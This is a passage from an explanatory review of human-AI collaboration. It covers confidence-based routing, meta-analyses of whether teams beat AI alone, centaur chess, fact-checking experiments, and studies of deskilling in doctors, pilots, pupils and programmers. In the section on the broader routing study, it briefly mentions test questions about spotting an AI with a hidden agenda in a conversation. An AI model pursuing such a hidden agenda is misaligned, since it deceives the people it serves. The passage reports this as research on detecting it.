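These bounds aren't reliable enough for a department to use in planning. The formula for the threshold holds only for partners whose accuracy is close to 50 percent. For two partners who are each 80 percent accurate, it gives a threshold correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1. The theorems also conflict when two partners are equally sensitive and their mistakes are unrelated, since one implies a gain and another limits the gain to zero.

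The general idea has better support. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. Combining the person's and the classifier's answers improved accuracy by 4.2 percent on average when the correlation was below the threshold. The improvement above the threshold was 0.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

A person and a machine are more likely to make different mistakes if they have different information. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a method that combines a person's answer with a classifier's probabilities as if the two were separate evidence. When people and the classifier looked at the same pictures, the combination did not work best with the best-calibrated classifier, because the method counted the same evidence twice. The researchers then paired a classifier that saw pictures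 of skin lesions with a simulated person who knew only the patient's age, sex and lesion location. This time, the best-calibrated classifier produced the best combination.

This is a reason for the benefits office to let the officer phone claimants. If she only rereads the file the machine has already scored, she is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

### Sending only some cases to a person

An office can also use *routing*, in which the machine decides some cases by itself and the rest go to a person. This gives the officer fewer correct machine answers to override by mistake.

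Suppose the machine is again 90 percent accurate on 1,000 claims and has low confidence in 200 of them. If its confidence is a good guide, most of its 100 errors, say 70, will be among those 200 claims. The office sends these claims to the officer, who gets 80 percent right, or 160, where the machine would have got 130. The combined accuracy rises to 93 percent, although she is less accurate overall than the machine.

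If the machine's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 claims sent to the officer are more or less a random sample, and the machine would get only about 20 of them wrong. The officer still gets 160 right, compared with the machine's 180, so overall accuracy falls to 88 percent.

Ideally, the router sends a case to the officer whenever she is more likely than the machine to be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that it can do this only if it can identify those cases. The more specialised her expertise, the more information about it the router needs, and a router with all her knowledge could make the decisions itself.

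The officer often knows something that isn't in the data. She may recognise the hostel's bank account on one claim and know nothing about the account on another. If the router's data doesn't distinguish the two claims, it has to send her both or neither. In general, no router without her information can match the ideal rule.

Routing by confidence may also stop working when circumstances change. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps rises steadily with the confidence threshold only if there are no "inversion zones", bands of confidence in which the machine is more accurate than it is on cases where it is more confident.

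With the flooded families from earlier, the machine would be highly confident about all sixty claims and wrong about every one. The router would keep those claims away from the officer and send her doubtful ones that the machine would more often have got right. Doku found a milder version of this problem in film recommendations. A system can base its confidence on how many ratings it has seen, which works when the problem is a lack of data. But when the system was tested on later ratings than it had learned from, using this measure to decide which predictions to withhold worked no better than choosing them at random.

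In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 members of the public. The questions covered knowledge, factual accuracy, long texts and detecting deception. The AI alone got 68.9 percent right, and the best routing method got 69.3 percent, about four more of the 952 questions. The study was far too small to show that such a difference was real.

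Routing questions to people could have helped on only the 8.9 percent of questions that the AI got wrong and people got right, and the routing missed most of that gain. On the deception questions, the AI was no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so the router could not use its confidence to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues note that experts might have done better than the public, particularly on the specialist questions.

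Even when a router sends the right cases to a person, the result depends on what the person does with them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in America's food-aid programme. Combining AI flags with ordinary review let 27 jurisdictions reach the study's target when reviewers corrected every genuine error the AI flagged, but only 24 when they corrected 60 percent of them. In the simulation, flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so any error the first reviewer doesn't correct remains.

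### When some mistakes are worse than others

So far, every mistake has counted the same. Suppose a machine reads 1,000 hospital scans with 90 percent accuracy, and a doctor with the officer's habits reviews them, correcting 30 errors but introducing 45, which lowers accuracy to 88.5 percent. Suppose also that the 30 errors she corrects are all tumours the machine missed, while the 45 she introduces all send healthy patients for an unnecessary second scan. If the hospital considers a missed tumour as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, she prevents harm equal to 600 unnecessary scans and causes harm equal to 45.

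A colleague might also correct 30 errors and introduce 45, but his corrections spare healthy patients a second scan, and his errors are missed tumours that the machine had found. His accuracy is also 88.5 percent, but the hospital should immediately stop him from reviewing scans.

When errors differ in harm, the reviewer's ratio must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*) multiplied by the harm of an error she introduces and divided by the harm of an error she corrects. The doctor's ratio is 6, and she would need more than 9 if all errors were equally harmful. Her overrides are therefore useful if the errors she corrects are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces.

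When one kind of error does more harm than the other, that also changes when the doctor should override the machine. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling real signals from noise. In this theory, the best threshold for raising an alarm depends on the harms and benefits of each outcome, and on whether a warning system has already raised one. If a missed tumour is as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, the doctor should order a second scan for a patient the machine has cleared whenever she thinks the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Many of her overrides will turn out to be unnecessary, so someone who judged her only by accuracy would think she was bad at her job.

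But the hospital could make the same trade without her by lowering the score at which the machine calls for a second scan. If this found the same 30 tumours with 40 unnecessary scans, adjusting the machine would be better than employing the doctor as a reviewer. If it took 200 unnecessary scans, employing her would be better, since she required only 45, provided that her time cost less than the 155 scans she saved.

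## Whether people with AI outperform AI alone

Most experiments on people working with AI don't measure how well the AI does the task by itself, so they can't test Bishop's claim.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. Their search of research published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126 papers, of which 74 gave results for all three. These 74 papers described 106 experiments with 370 separate results.

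### What the 2024 meta-analysis found

The experiments kept score in different ways. One might count correct answers, while another measured how far a forecast was from the truth. To combine them, the researchers converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of one group − average score of the other) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the upward bias in differences measured in small experiments. With 20 people in each group, *J* is 0.98.

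Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, people working with an AI average 69.6, and the standard deviation is 15. Ignoring the small correction, *g* is 9.6/15, or 0.64. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the AI does better than about 74 percent of people without it.

Across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64, so the AI helped them a good deal. But they did worse, by an average of 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. An organisation that cared only about the score would, on average, have done better using only the stronger of the two.

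The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat them both, by 0.46 over the people alone, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Bishop's "always" is therefore wrong, specifically for tasks where the AI is ahead. The AI also helped people most on these tasks, by 0.74 compared with working alone, so they could easily have believed that the partnership was a success.

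Two tasks from one of the studies show the contrast. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the second they classified pictures of birds. The experimenters recruited from the same pool of people and used the same interface for both tasks, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time in each. The table also includes the two medical studies described in the previous section, of doctors examining the bowel and radiologists reading knee scans.

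| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |

People and AI together did better than either alone in the two tasks where people outperformed the AI. In the other two, the AI would have done better alone. The radiologists gained only about one percentage point from seeing the AI's answers, even though the AI was four points better than they were.

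Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. This skill was important because in more than 95 percent of the systems they analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer.

Another, simpler reason may be that when two partners disagree, the less accurate one is usually wrong, as the example of the benefits officer in the previous section showed. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the person would have been right in about 31 percent of the hotel reviews that only one of them judged correctly, and in about 61 percent of such bird pictures. Someone judging birds could therefore do better than the AI by always keeping her own opinion.

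But the people judging birds did much more than stick to their own opinions. To raise accuracy from the AI's 73 percent to 90 percent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes the AI made in every 100 pictures.

The kind of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better partner by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. That gain came from only 34 results and could have been chance, but chance can't easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task. The researchers think that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with a lot of routine work, which an AI can do as well as a person or better. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and then the person had to choose between their answers.

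In these experiments, adding an explanation or a confidence level to the AI's advice made no significant difference, though designers often hope that either will help people use the advice better.

### The 2026 update

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers. In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis of generative AI, which produces text and images. It draws on an almost entirely different set of studies, and AI agents do most of the work of analyzing them.

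The agents started with 1,759 records from databases and earlier reviews. Whenever a paper met the criteria, which the researchers had fixed in advance, the agents looked up every paper it cited and every paper that cited it, which brought the total to 15,495. They read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. They then read those in full, kept 420, and extracted 1,955 results from them. The researchers plan for the agents to repeat the process as new studies appear, so the figures will change.

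So far, the results for generative AI look much like the earlier ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that generative AI improved people's performance, with an average effect size of 0.53, but that people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of 0.35. The earlier meta-analysis found a loss of 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that teams have become worse. There is also no sign that better AI has led teams to usually outperform both the person and the AI working alone.

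Only 171 of the 1,955 results, or 9 percent, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The figure for synergy therefore depends on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from 0.35 to 0.20.

The estimate of augmentation may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, possibly because small experiments are more likely to be published if their results are impressive. A standard check for missing studies found none, but the researchers say this isn't conclusive.

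It is also uncertain whether AI agents can be trusted to do a meta-analysis of this kind. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company check 30 more. That model agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about abstracts and 83 percent of those about full papers, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. This is encouraging, but the samples were small, and the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

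The average is also a poor guide to any particular workplace. The researchers estimated that about 94 percent of the variation in synergy came from real differences between the experiments rather than from chance. Some pairs did very well and others very badly. All the papers were peer-reviewed, which often takes a year or more, so many of the AI systems in them were probably out of date by October 2026.

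The researchers looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better results. As before, people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. They also gained more when it explained its answers, although explanations had made no difference in the earlier meta-analysis. Workers recruited through online crowdsourcing sites gained less than other people. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI did different parts of the task.

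These findings are best treated as ideas for new experiments. The researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, and testing twenty irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold will, on average, make one look important by chance. The features also overlap. For instance, experiments that divided up the work might also have used more skilled people.

### Freestyle chess

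Advocates of human-AI teams have long used chess as their main example. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, "freestyle" tournaments let players use computers however they liked during a game. Enthusiasts called a human and computer playing together a "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth.

Two American amateurs won the first big freestyle chess tournament, in 2005, against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov wrote that the teams of humans and computers had dominated even the strongest computers. He concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

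One tournament is weak evidence because luck plays a large part in who wins. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan studied all eight tournaments in the same series, held from 2005 to 2008. He compared 850 performances by freestyle players with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He used Stockfish 4, a stronger chess program (or "engine") from 2013, to judge the moves.

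He first measured how often a player chose the move that Stockfish 4 would have chosen. Freestyle players had 85 of the top 100 performances, when they should have had about 50 if they and lone computers had been equally good. But when he measured how bad the mistakes were, using how much each move worsened Stockfish's evaluation of the position, freestyle players had slightly fewer than half of the top places.

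The teams found the best move more often than the computers did, but their mistakes did no less damage overall. Regan's method may also have been unfair to the teams, because any human idea too deep for Stockfish 4 to evaluate correctly would have counted as a mistake. The program usually spent less than 20 seconds on a move, much less time than the players had. On the other hand, a team that consulted several engines might have matched Stockfish's choices more often without any special human insight.

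The results are some evidence that centaurs (people playing with engines) outperformed engines alone in those years, though weaker evidence than the popular story suggests. They don't show what happened when the engines improved.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to choose each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, so its world championship has become a contest between people using computers.

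Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd championship, argues that people still matter. He says that his best new ideas were "computer checked but human inspired and directed" (Edwards, 2023, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*). His favourite example is a bishop move against the Russian champion in 2017. Engines rejected it, even after days of analysis, because it seemed to lose a knight. But when Edwards played through the next few moves and ran the engine again, its evaluation showed that he was winning.

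This is a convincing example of synergy. The engine would not have played the move, and Edwards could not have been sure of it without the engine. But this was in 2017. Edwards writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that everything changed when neural-network engines arrived, and that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

The game he chose from the 32nd final to show what humans can still do was a draw. He planned to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward, a square or two at a time. It took 37 moves to get the pawn to the first square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50 such moves, so he had to try something else.

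The results of the 32nd final show how hard winning has become. Each of the 17 players played all the others, and 119 of the 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. The other 16 players drew 116 of their 120 games with each other. Edwards won two games and tied with three others for first place, then took the title on a tiebreak by 68.25 points to 68. He says one of his wins came from a clerical error.

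Finals used to be much less even. *17th Correspondence World Championship* lists a winner in 58 of the 136 games of a final that began in 2002. Excluding the 26 games lost by the two weakest players leaves 32 decisive games, compared with four in Edwards's final without its weakest player. The winner of the 24th final, which ended in 2011, won six of his 16 games, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*. Three wins were enough to win the 27th final, according to *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*, and the 29th, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

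More recently, the usual tiebreaks have sometimes failed to produce a single champion. The American correspondence league CCLA lists three joint winners of the 31st championship. Ten players shared the 33rd, which ended in 2025.

Edwards says draws are common because the best players have learned to work with their engines, which takes a great deal of time. He calls it "a fantasy" that anyone could draw with them by running Stockfish on a laptop. Sceptics reply that engines now play far better than any person, so players should buy more computing power and follow the engine's advice.

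Some of Edwards's own evidence supports the sceptics. He says Russian players finished near the bottom of a recent team championship mainly because sanctions had cut them off from powerful computers. These were strong players who knew how to work with engines, so if he is right, their skill didn't make up for weaker machines.

ICCF results from a 2025 qualifying group are also a problem for his view. Six players with ratings from 1938 to 2410 drew every game with each other. Under the usual rating formula, the highest-rated of the six should have scored about 94 percent against the lowest-rated, but he scored 50 percent. The simplest explanation is that the engines had cancelled out the difference in skill, although the lower-rated players may also have been better with computers than their ratings suggested.

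These results can't fully settle the argument, because every game had a person on both sides. A draw between two people with engines could mean that both contributed a lot or that neither contributed anything. A direct test would be to have a beginner copy an engine's moves in a hundred games against people like Edwards. If the beginner drew every game, the experts' ideas, however good, would have made no difference to the results.

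Human partners may no longer be able to add anything to chess engines. If an engine never makes a losing mistake, its opponent can't do better than draw, even with a human helping to find better moves. Chess therefore offered a clear case of synergy in 2017 but doesn't today. The 2005 centaur result, which people cite as proof that human-AI teams are stronger, depended on the engines of the time.

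### Checking facts

The strongest recent case for synergy comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recruited the people online and did not select for fact-checking experience.

The AI split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict on the sentence's accuracy. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that produced that verdict. For example, if all 50 attempts were usable and 40 produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's confidence in that verdict was 80 percent.

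The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for an individual person and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among several people. When AI is clearly better than people, as it was here, human-AI teams normally do worse than the AI alone.

But the researchers used routing rather than having people review the AI's answers. The AI decided alone when it was more than 62 percent confident, and people decided the remaining 280 sentences, about 15 percent of the total. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of those sentences, and a majority of people were right on 71.3 percent. Accuracy over all the sentences rose to 89.3 percent.

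The researchers then tried to help people with the 280 hard sentences by showing them parts of the AI's work, although people were already better than the AI on these sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided people on the sentences the AI got right but worse on the ones it got wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

People did better when they saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the AI would have been right, and was no worse than before when it would have been wrong. The AI was good at finding relevant pages even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them, and people who didn't see its conclusion had to reach their own.

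With this help, majority votes were correct on 84.5 percent of the hard sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent. The number of mistakes fell from about 236 with the AI alone to about 167 with the combination.

This is synergy, but it took several people per sentence. An office that sent each hard case to a single officer might do less well. The researchers also chose the 62 percent cut-off because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so it might work a little less well on new ones. The "correct" answers came from other human raters, whom the researchers considered more reliable. If people share certain mistakes, this would have made the human answers look slightly better than they were.

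Practice may explain some of the final improvement, too. Many of the people who saw the evidence could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people with more practice did much better without any help, and the combination reached 90.3 percent. By then, showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. AI assistance that helps beginners may therefore hurt their performance once they have improved.

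### Why a broader test found almost no gain

Rishub Jain, who led the fact-checking study, also led the study by Xu and colleagues that tested routing on a much wider range of questions. The best combination in that study was right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone. If that gain was real, a study of this size had only about a one in 19 chance of detecting it.

The AI had a bigger lead in this study. People's majority vote was right on 49.9 percent of the questions, 19 percentage points below the AI, whereas the fact-checkers had trailed by seven points. But the size of the lead alone doesn't explain the difference, because whether routing helps depends on how well people answer the questions they receive.

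On the hard sentences in the fact-checking study, people were 11 points ahead of the AI. But on the 122 questions where Xu and colleagues' AI was least confident, the AI was right 37.7 percent of the time and people 28.4 percent. The AI's confidence was low because the questions were hard, and people found them even harder. Sending those questions to people would usually have lowered accuracy.

The kind of question probably explains much of this. A fact-checker can look up whether a sentence is true, and people could look up the answers to some of the questions in the broader study. Other questions required specialist knowledge that a member of the public couldn't learn in a few minutes. On one set of very difficult academic questions, the AI got 19.3 percent right and people 12.5 percent, so neither had much to contribute.

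The two studies also measured the AI's confidence differently. The fact-checking study used how often the AI's 50 attempts agreed. Xu and colleagues asked their AI how confident it was, after finding that its answers to this matched its accuracy better than agreement between attempts did. Its stated confidence still didn't identify the questions where people could help. They also chose their cut-offs on one set of questions and tested them on another, a stricter test than the fact-checking study used.

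In one set of questions about deception, which involved spotting an AI with a hidden agenda, people were right 83.3 percent of the time and the AI 81.7 percent. People were better at detecting manipulation, and the AI was better at detecting technical threats. A good router could have used this difference, but a router that relied on the AI's confidence could not.

People's accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's own accuracy, when they saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Most of the gain came on questions where the AI's first choice was right. Where it was wrong, people improved by only about five points, which could have been chance. They tended to favour the first answer on the screen, even when the second was correct. As in the fact-checking study, seeing the AI's answers did much more to help people agree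 with its correct answers than to help them notice its mistakes.

In fact-checking, some cases were hard for the AI but easier for people, and the AI's confidence could be used to identify them. The broader study had fewer such cases and no reliable way to identify them.

### Splitting up the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI answered the same question. They could instead do different parts of a task. For example, someone writing a report might decide what to argue while the AI looks up the figures and checks the spelling.

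The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with so few results this could easily have been luck. The 2026 update also found better results when the partners did different parts of a task, though the researchers had not tested whether the division caused the improvement.

Xu and colleagues had their AI break each of its hardest questions into smaller ones, about nine on average, and answer them. People then answered the ones the AI was unsure about, and the AI combined the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but lowered it by more than 40 on difficult science questions. These figures are very rough because they come from small numbers of questions.

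Having an AI break the task into smaller questions didn't help people detect deception at all. If the task was to decide whether another AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the first AI produced smaller questions about gardening. People could answer all of them correctly without considering whether the other AI was being deceptive. Whoever divides a task has to understand its purpose, and in this experiment that job had been given to the AI.

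In some cases, neither partner could do the job alone. A plumber who can't read Polish might install a boiler by using an app to translate its Polish manual. She couldn't follow the manual without the app, and the app can't install a boiler, so Bishop's claim is obviously true here.

The meta-analyses leave out jobs like this because they measure synergy by comparing the pair with each partner working alone. They may underestimate how useful human-AI teams are in everyday life, where people often use AI for the part they can't do themselves. The benefits officer's job is partly like the plumber's, since the algorithm can't phone a claimant to ask about a hostel.

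## Whether working with AI preserves understanding and skill

What people achieve with an AI's help doesn't show what they could do or explain without it. A plumber with a translation app can install a boiler using a Polish manual, for example, but she still can't read Polish. To measure what people can do or explain on their own, researchers have to test them without the AI.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why working with automation might erode skill. She was writing about industrial plants, where designers automated every task they could and left the rest to the operators. The operator mostly watched, and took over when something went wrong. Taking over from a malfunctioning machine requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day, but an operator who only watches gets less practice.

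Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who spend years watching an automated process may become beginners again. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. When the process starts to swing, operators who have lost this skill can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their correction. Knowledge also fades without use, as anyone can confirm by trying to recall a school subject they haven't thought about since passing the exam.

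The operators of her day had learned their skills by running plants by hand, but she pointed out that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Similarly, a benefits officer who investigated fraud for ten years before the model arrived might become worse at spotting false documents, which would be deskilling. Her successor, who has only ever reviewed flagged claims, might never learn to spot them. Ke and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in a 2026 article on medical education. Or the experienced officer might become worse at spotting fraud but better at knowing when the model is unreliable.

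### Experts who stop practising

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even when they said they rarely practised, which is better than Bainbridge might have predicted. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are normally automated, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. But the researchers had no record of how well these pilots did these tasks before they got used to automation, so we can't tell how much ability they had lost.

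The best-known evidence that AI deskills experts includes data from before the AI was introduced. It comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021. The AI, which marks suspected growths on the screen, came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

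The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the change. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

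Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 percent more than in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the inspection. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

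The examinations done with AI give another reason for doubt. A meta-analysis of 20 trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. Yet with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier, though this difference could have been due to chance. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, their detection rate with AI should have been higher than the earlier rate. Detection may have been low both with and without AI because the extra work or the different patients lowered it, or because doctors who had become less attentive also benefited less from the AI.

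Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same numbers differently. They suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group used AI on other days and had become worse at working without it.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. The study included 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and the others stayed about the same.

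These doctors all worked both with and without AI, so they might have improved just as much if the centre had never bought it. The team's *Reply to Henry and East*, written after other doctors questioned the study, says that research on deskilling in colonoscopy varies too much in length, population and method for a definitive conclusion. That seems right. Experienced doctors may lose some skill when they work with AI, but no study has yet shown this with a design that could rule out other explanations.

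### Beginners who never learn

Never-skilling is easier to test, because researchers can assign beginners at random to learn with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment in a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. Some practised without technology, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints but not answers. They then took a test without AI.

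According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, pupils who used the ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems than those who practised without technology, but then scored 17 percent lower on the test. Pupils who used the version that gave hints solved 127 percent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who practised without technology.

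A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the pupils without AI were learning least. The hints prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did but produced no extra learning, even though the pupils who received them did more than twice as well in practice.

Working adults may have more reason to learn, or at least more experience of learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who regularly used Python to do two tasks with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none had used before. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write the complete solution. All the participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

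The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap in its summary, with averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some programmers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. But everyone who used AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

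The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

In the first pilot, 35 percent of the comparison group used AI even though they were supposed to work without it. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of the participants' screens.

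Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also asked whether people give up more easily after using AI. In the first of their three experiments, adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent. People who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

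Liu and colleagues noticed a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still meet that threshold by using the AI's answers. The AI group may therefore have included more people who were already bad at fractions.

In the second experiment, everyone took a short test beforehand, and the results determined who was excluded. Among the remaining 585 people, the AI group again did worse, solving 71 percent of the problems compared with 77 percent for the others, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The AI group skipped 10 percent and the others 7 percent, a difference that could have been chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension and had 168 people in the final sample. Those who had used AI answered 76 percent of the last questions correctly and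 skipped 8 percent, while the others answered 89 percent correctly and skipped 1 percent.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, people who had used a chatbot probably did worse without it because many of them had warmed up on very few problems, while those who had worked alone had warmed up on a dozen. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is too short for adults to forget how to add fractions. Some may also have been annoyed to lose their help, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Everyone was tested immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. As evidence of longer-lasting harm, Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework did worse later on.

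These experiments show fairly firmly that people learn less when an AI gives them the answers, at least over an hour or a few lessons. They don't show whether someone who works with AI for five years will end up less capable, because she could make up for a bad start in that time. Some evidence from colonoscopy also points the other way. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), cited in the reply by Okumura's team, found that trainees who had AI in their initial training did better in their later colonoscopies.

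### Do people notice what they haven't learned?

A pupil who knows she has learned very little can go back and practise. But in the Turkish experiment, many pupils who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work. They had just got a lot of problems right and had no simple way of telling how many they would have got right alone.

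The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study judged their learning more realistically. On average, those who had used AI reported learning less than those who had not, and they had in fact learned less. They may have been better judges because they had learned new libraries before and knew what it felt like. But these are group averages, so individual programmers could still have badly misjudged how much they had learned.

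People who use AI sometimes overrate their own grasp of a subject. This is a more ordinary version of the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett feared among scientists. Here the researchers could compare people's sense of their own understanding with a test. A benefits office usually has no such test, so an officer who has agreed with a good fraud model's results for years may feel like an expert on fraud, and nobody will find out whether she is one until the model fails.

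People could also underestimate what they can do alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work without help don't find out what they are capable of, which might be why they give up. The researchers didn't measure this, but it would explain why some people skipped problems when there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

### People who learned from machines

The best examples of people learning from AI come from board games. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Strong Go programs later became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared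 with the move the program would have chosen.

Professionals made significantly better moves after programs had surpassed them. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves. Because professionals can't consult a program during a game, these results measure what they can do without AI, as the school test did.

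Some of the improvement could come from memory. A player who has memorised a program's usual opening may play it perfectly without being able to explain its purpose. Every professional also got access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of professionals without them.

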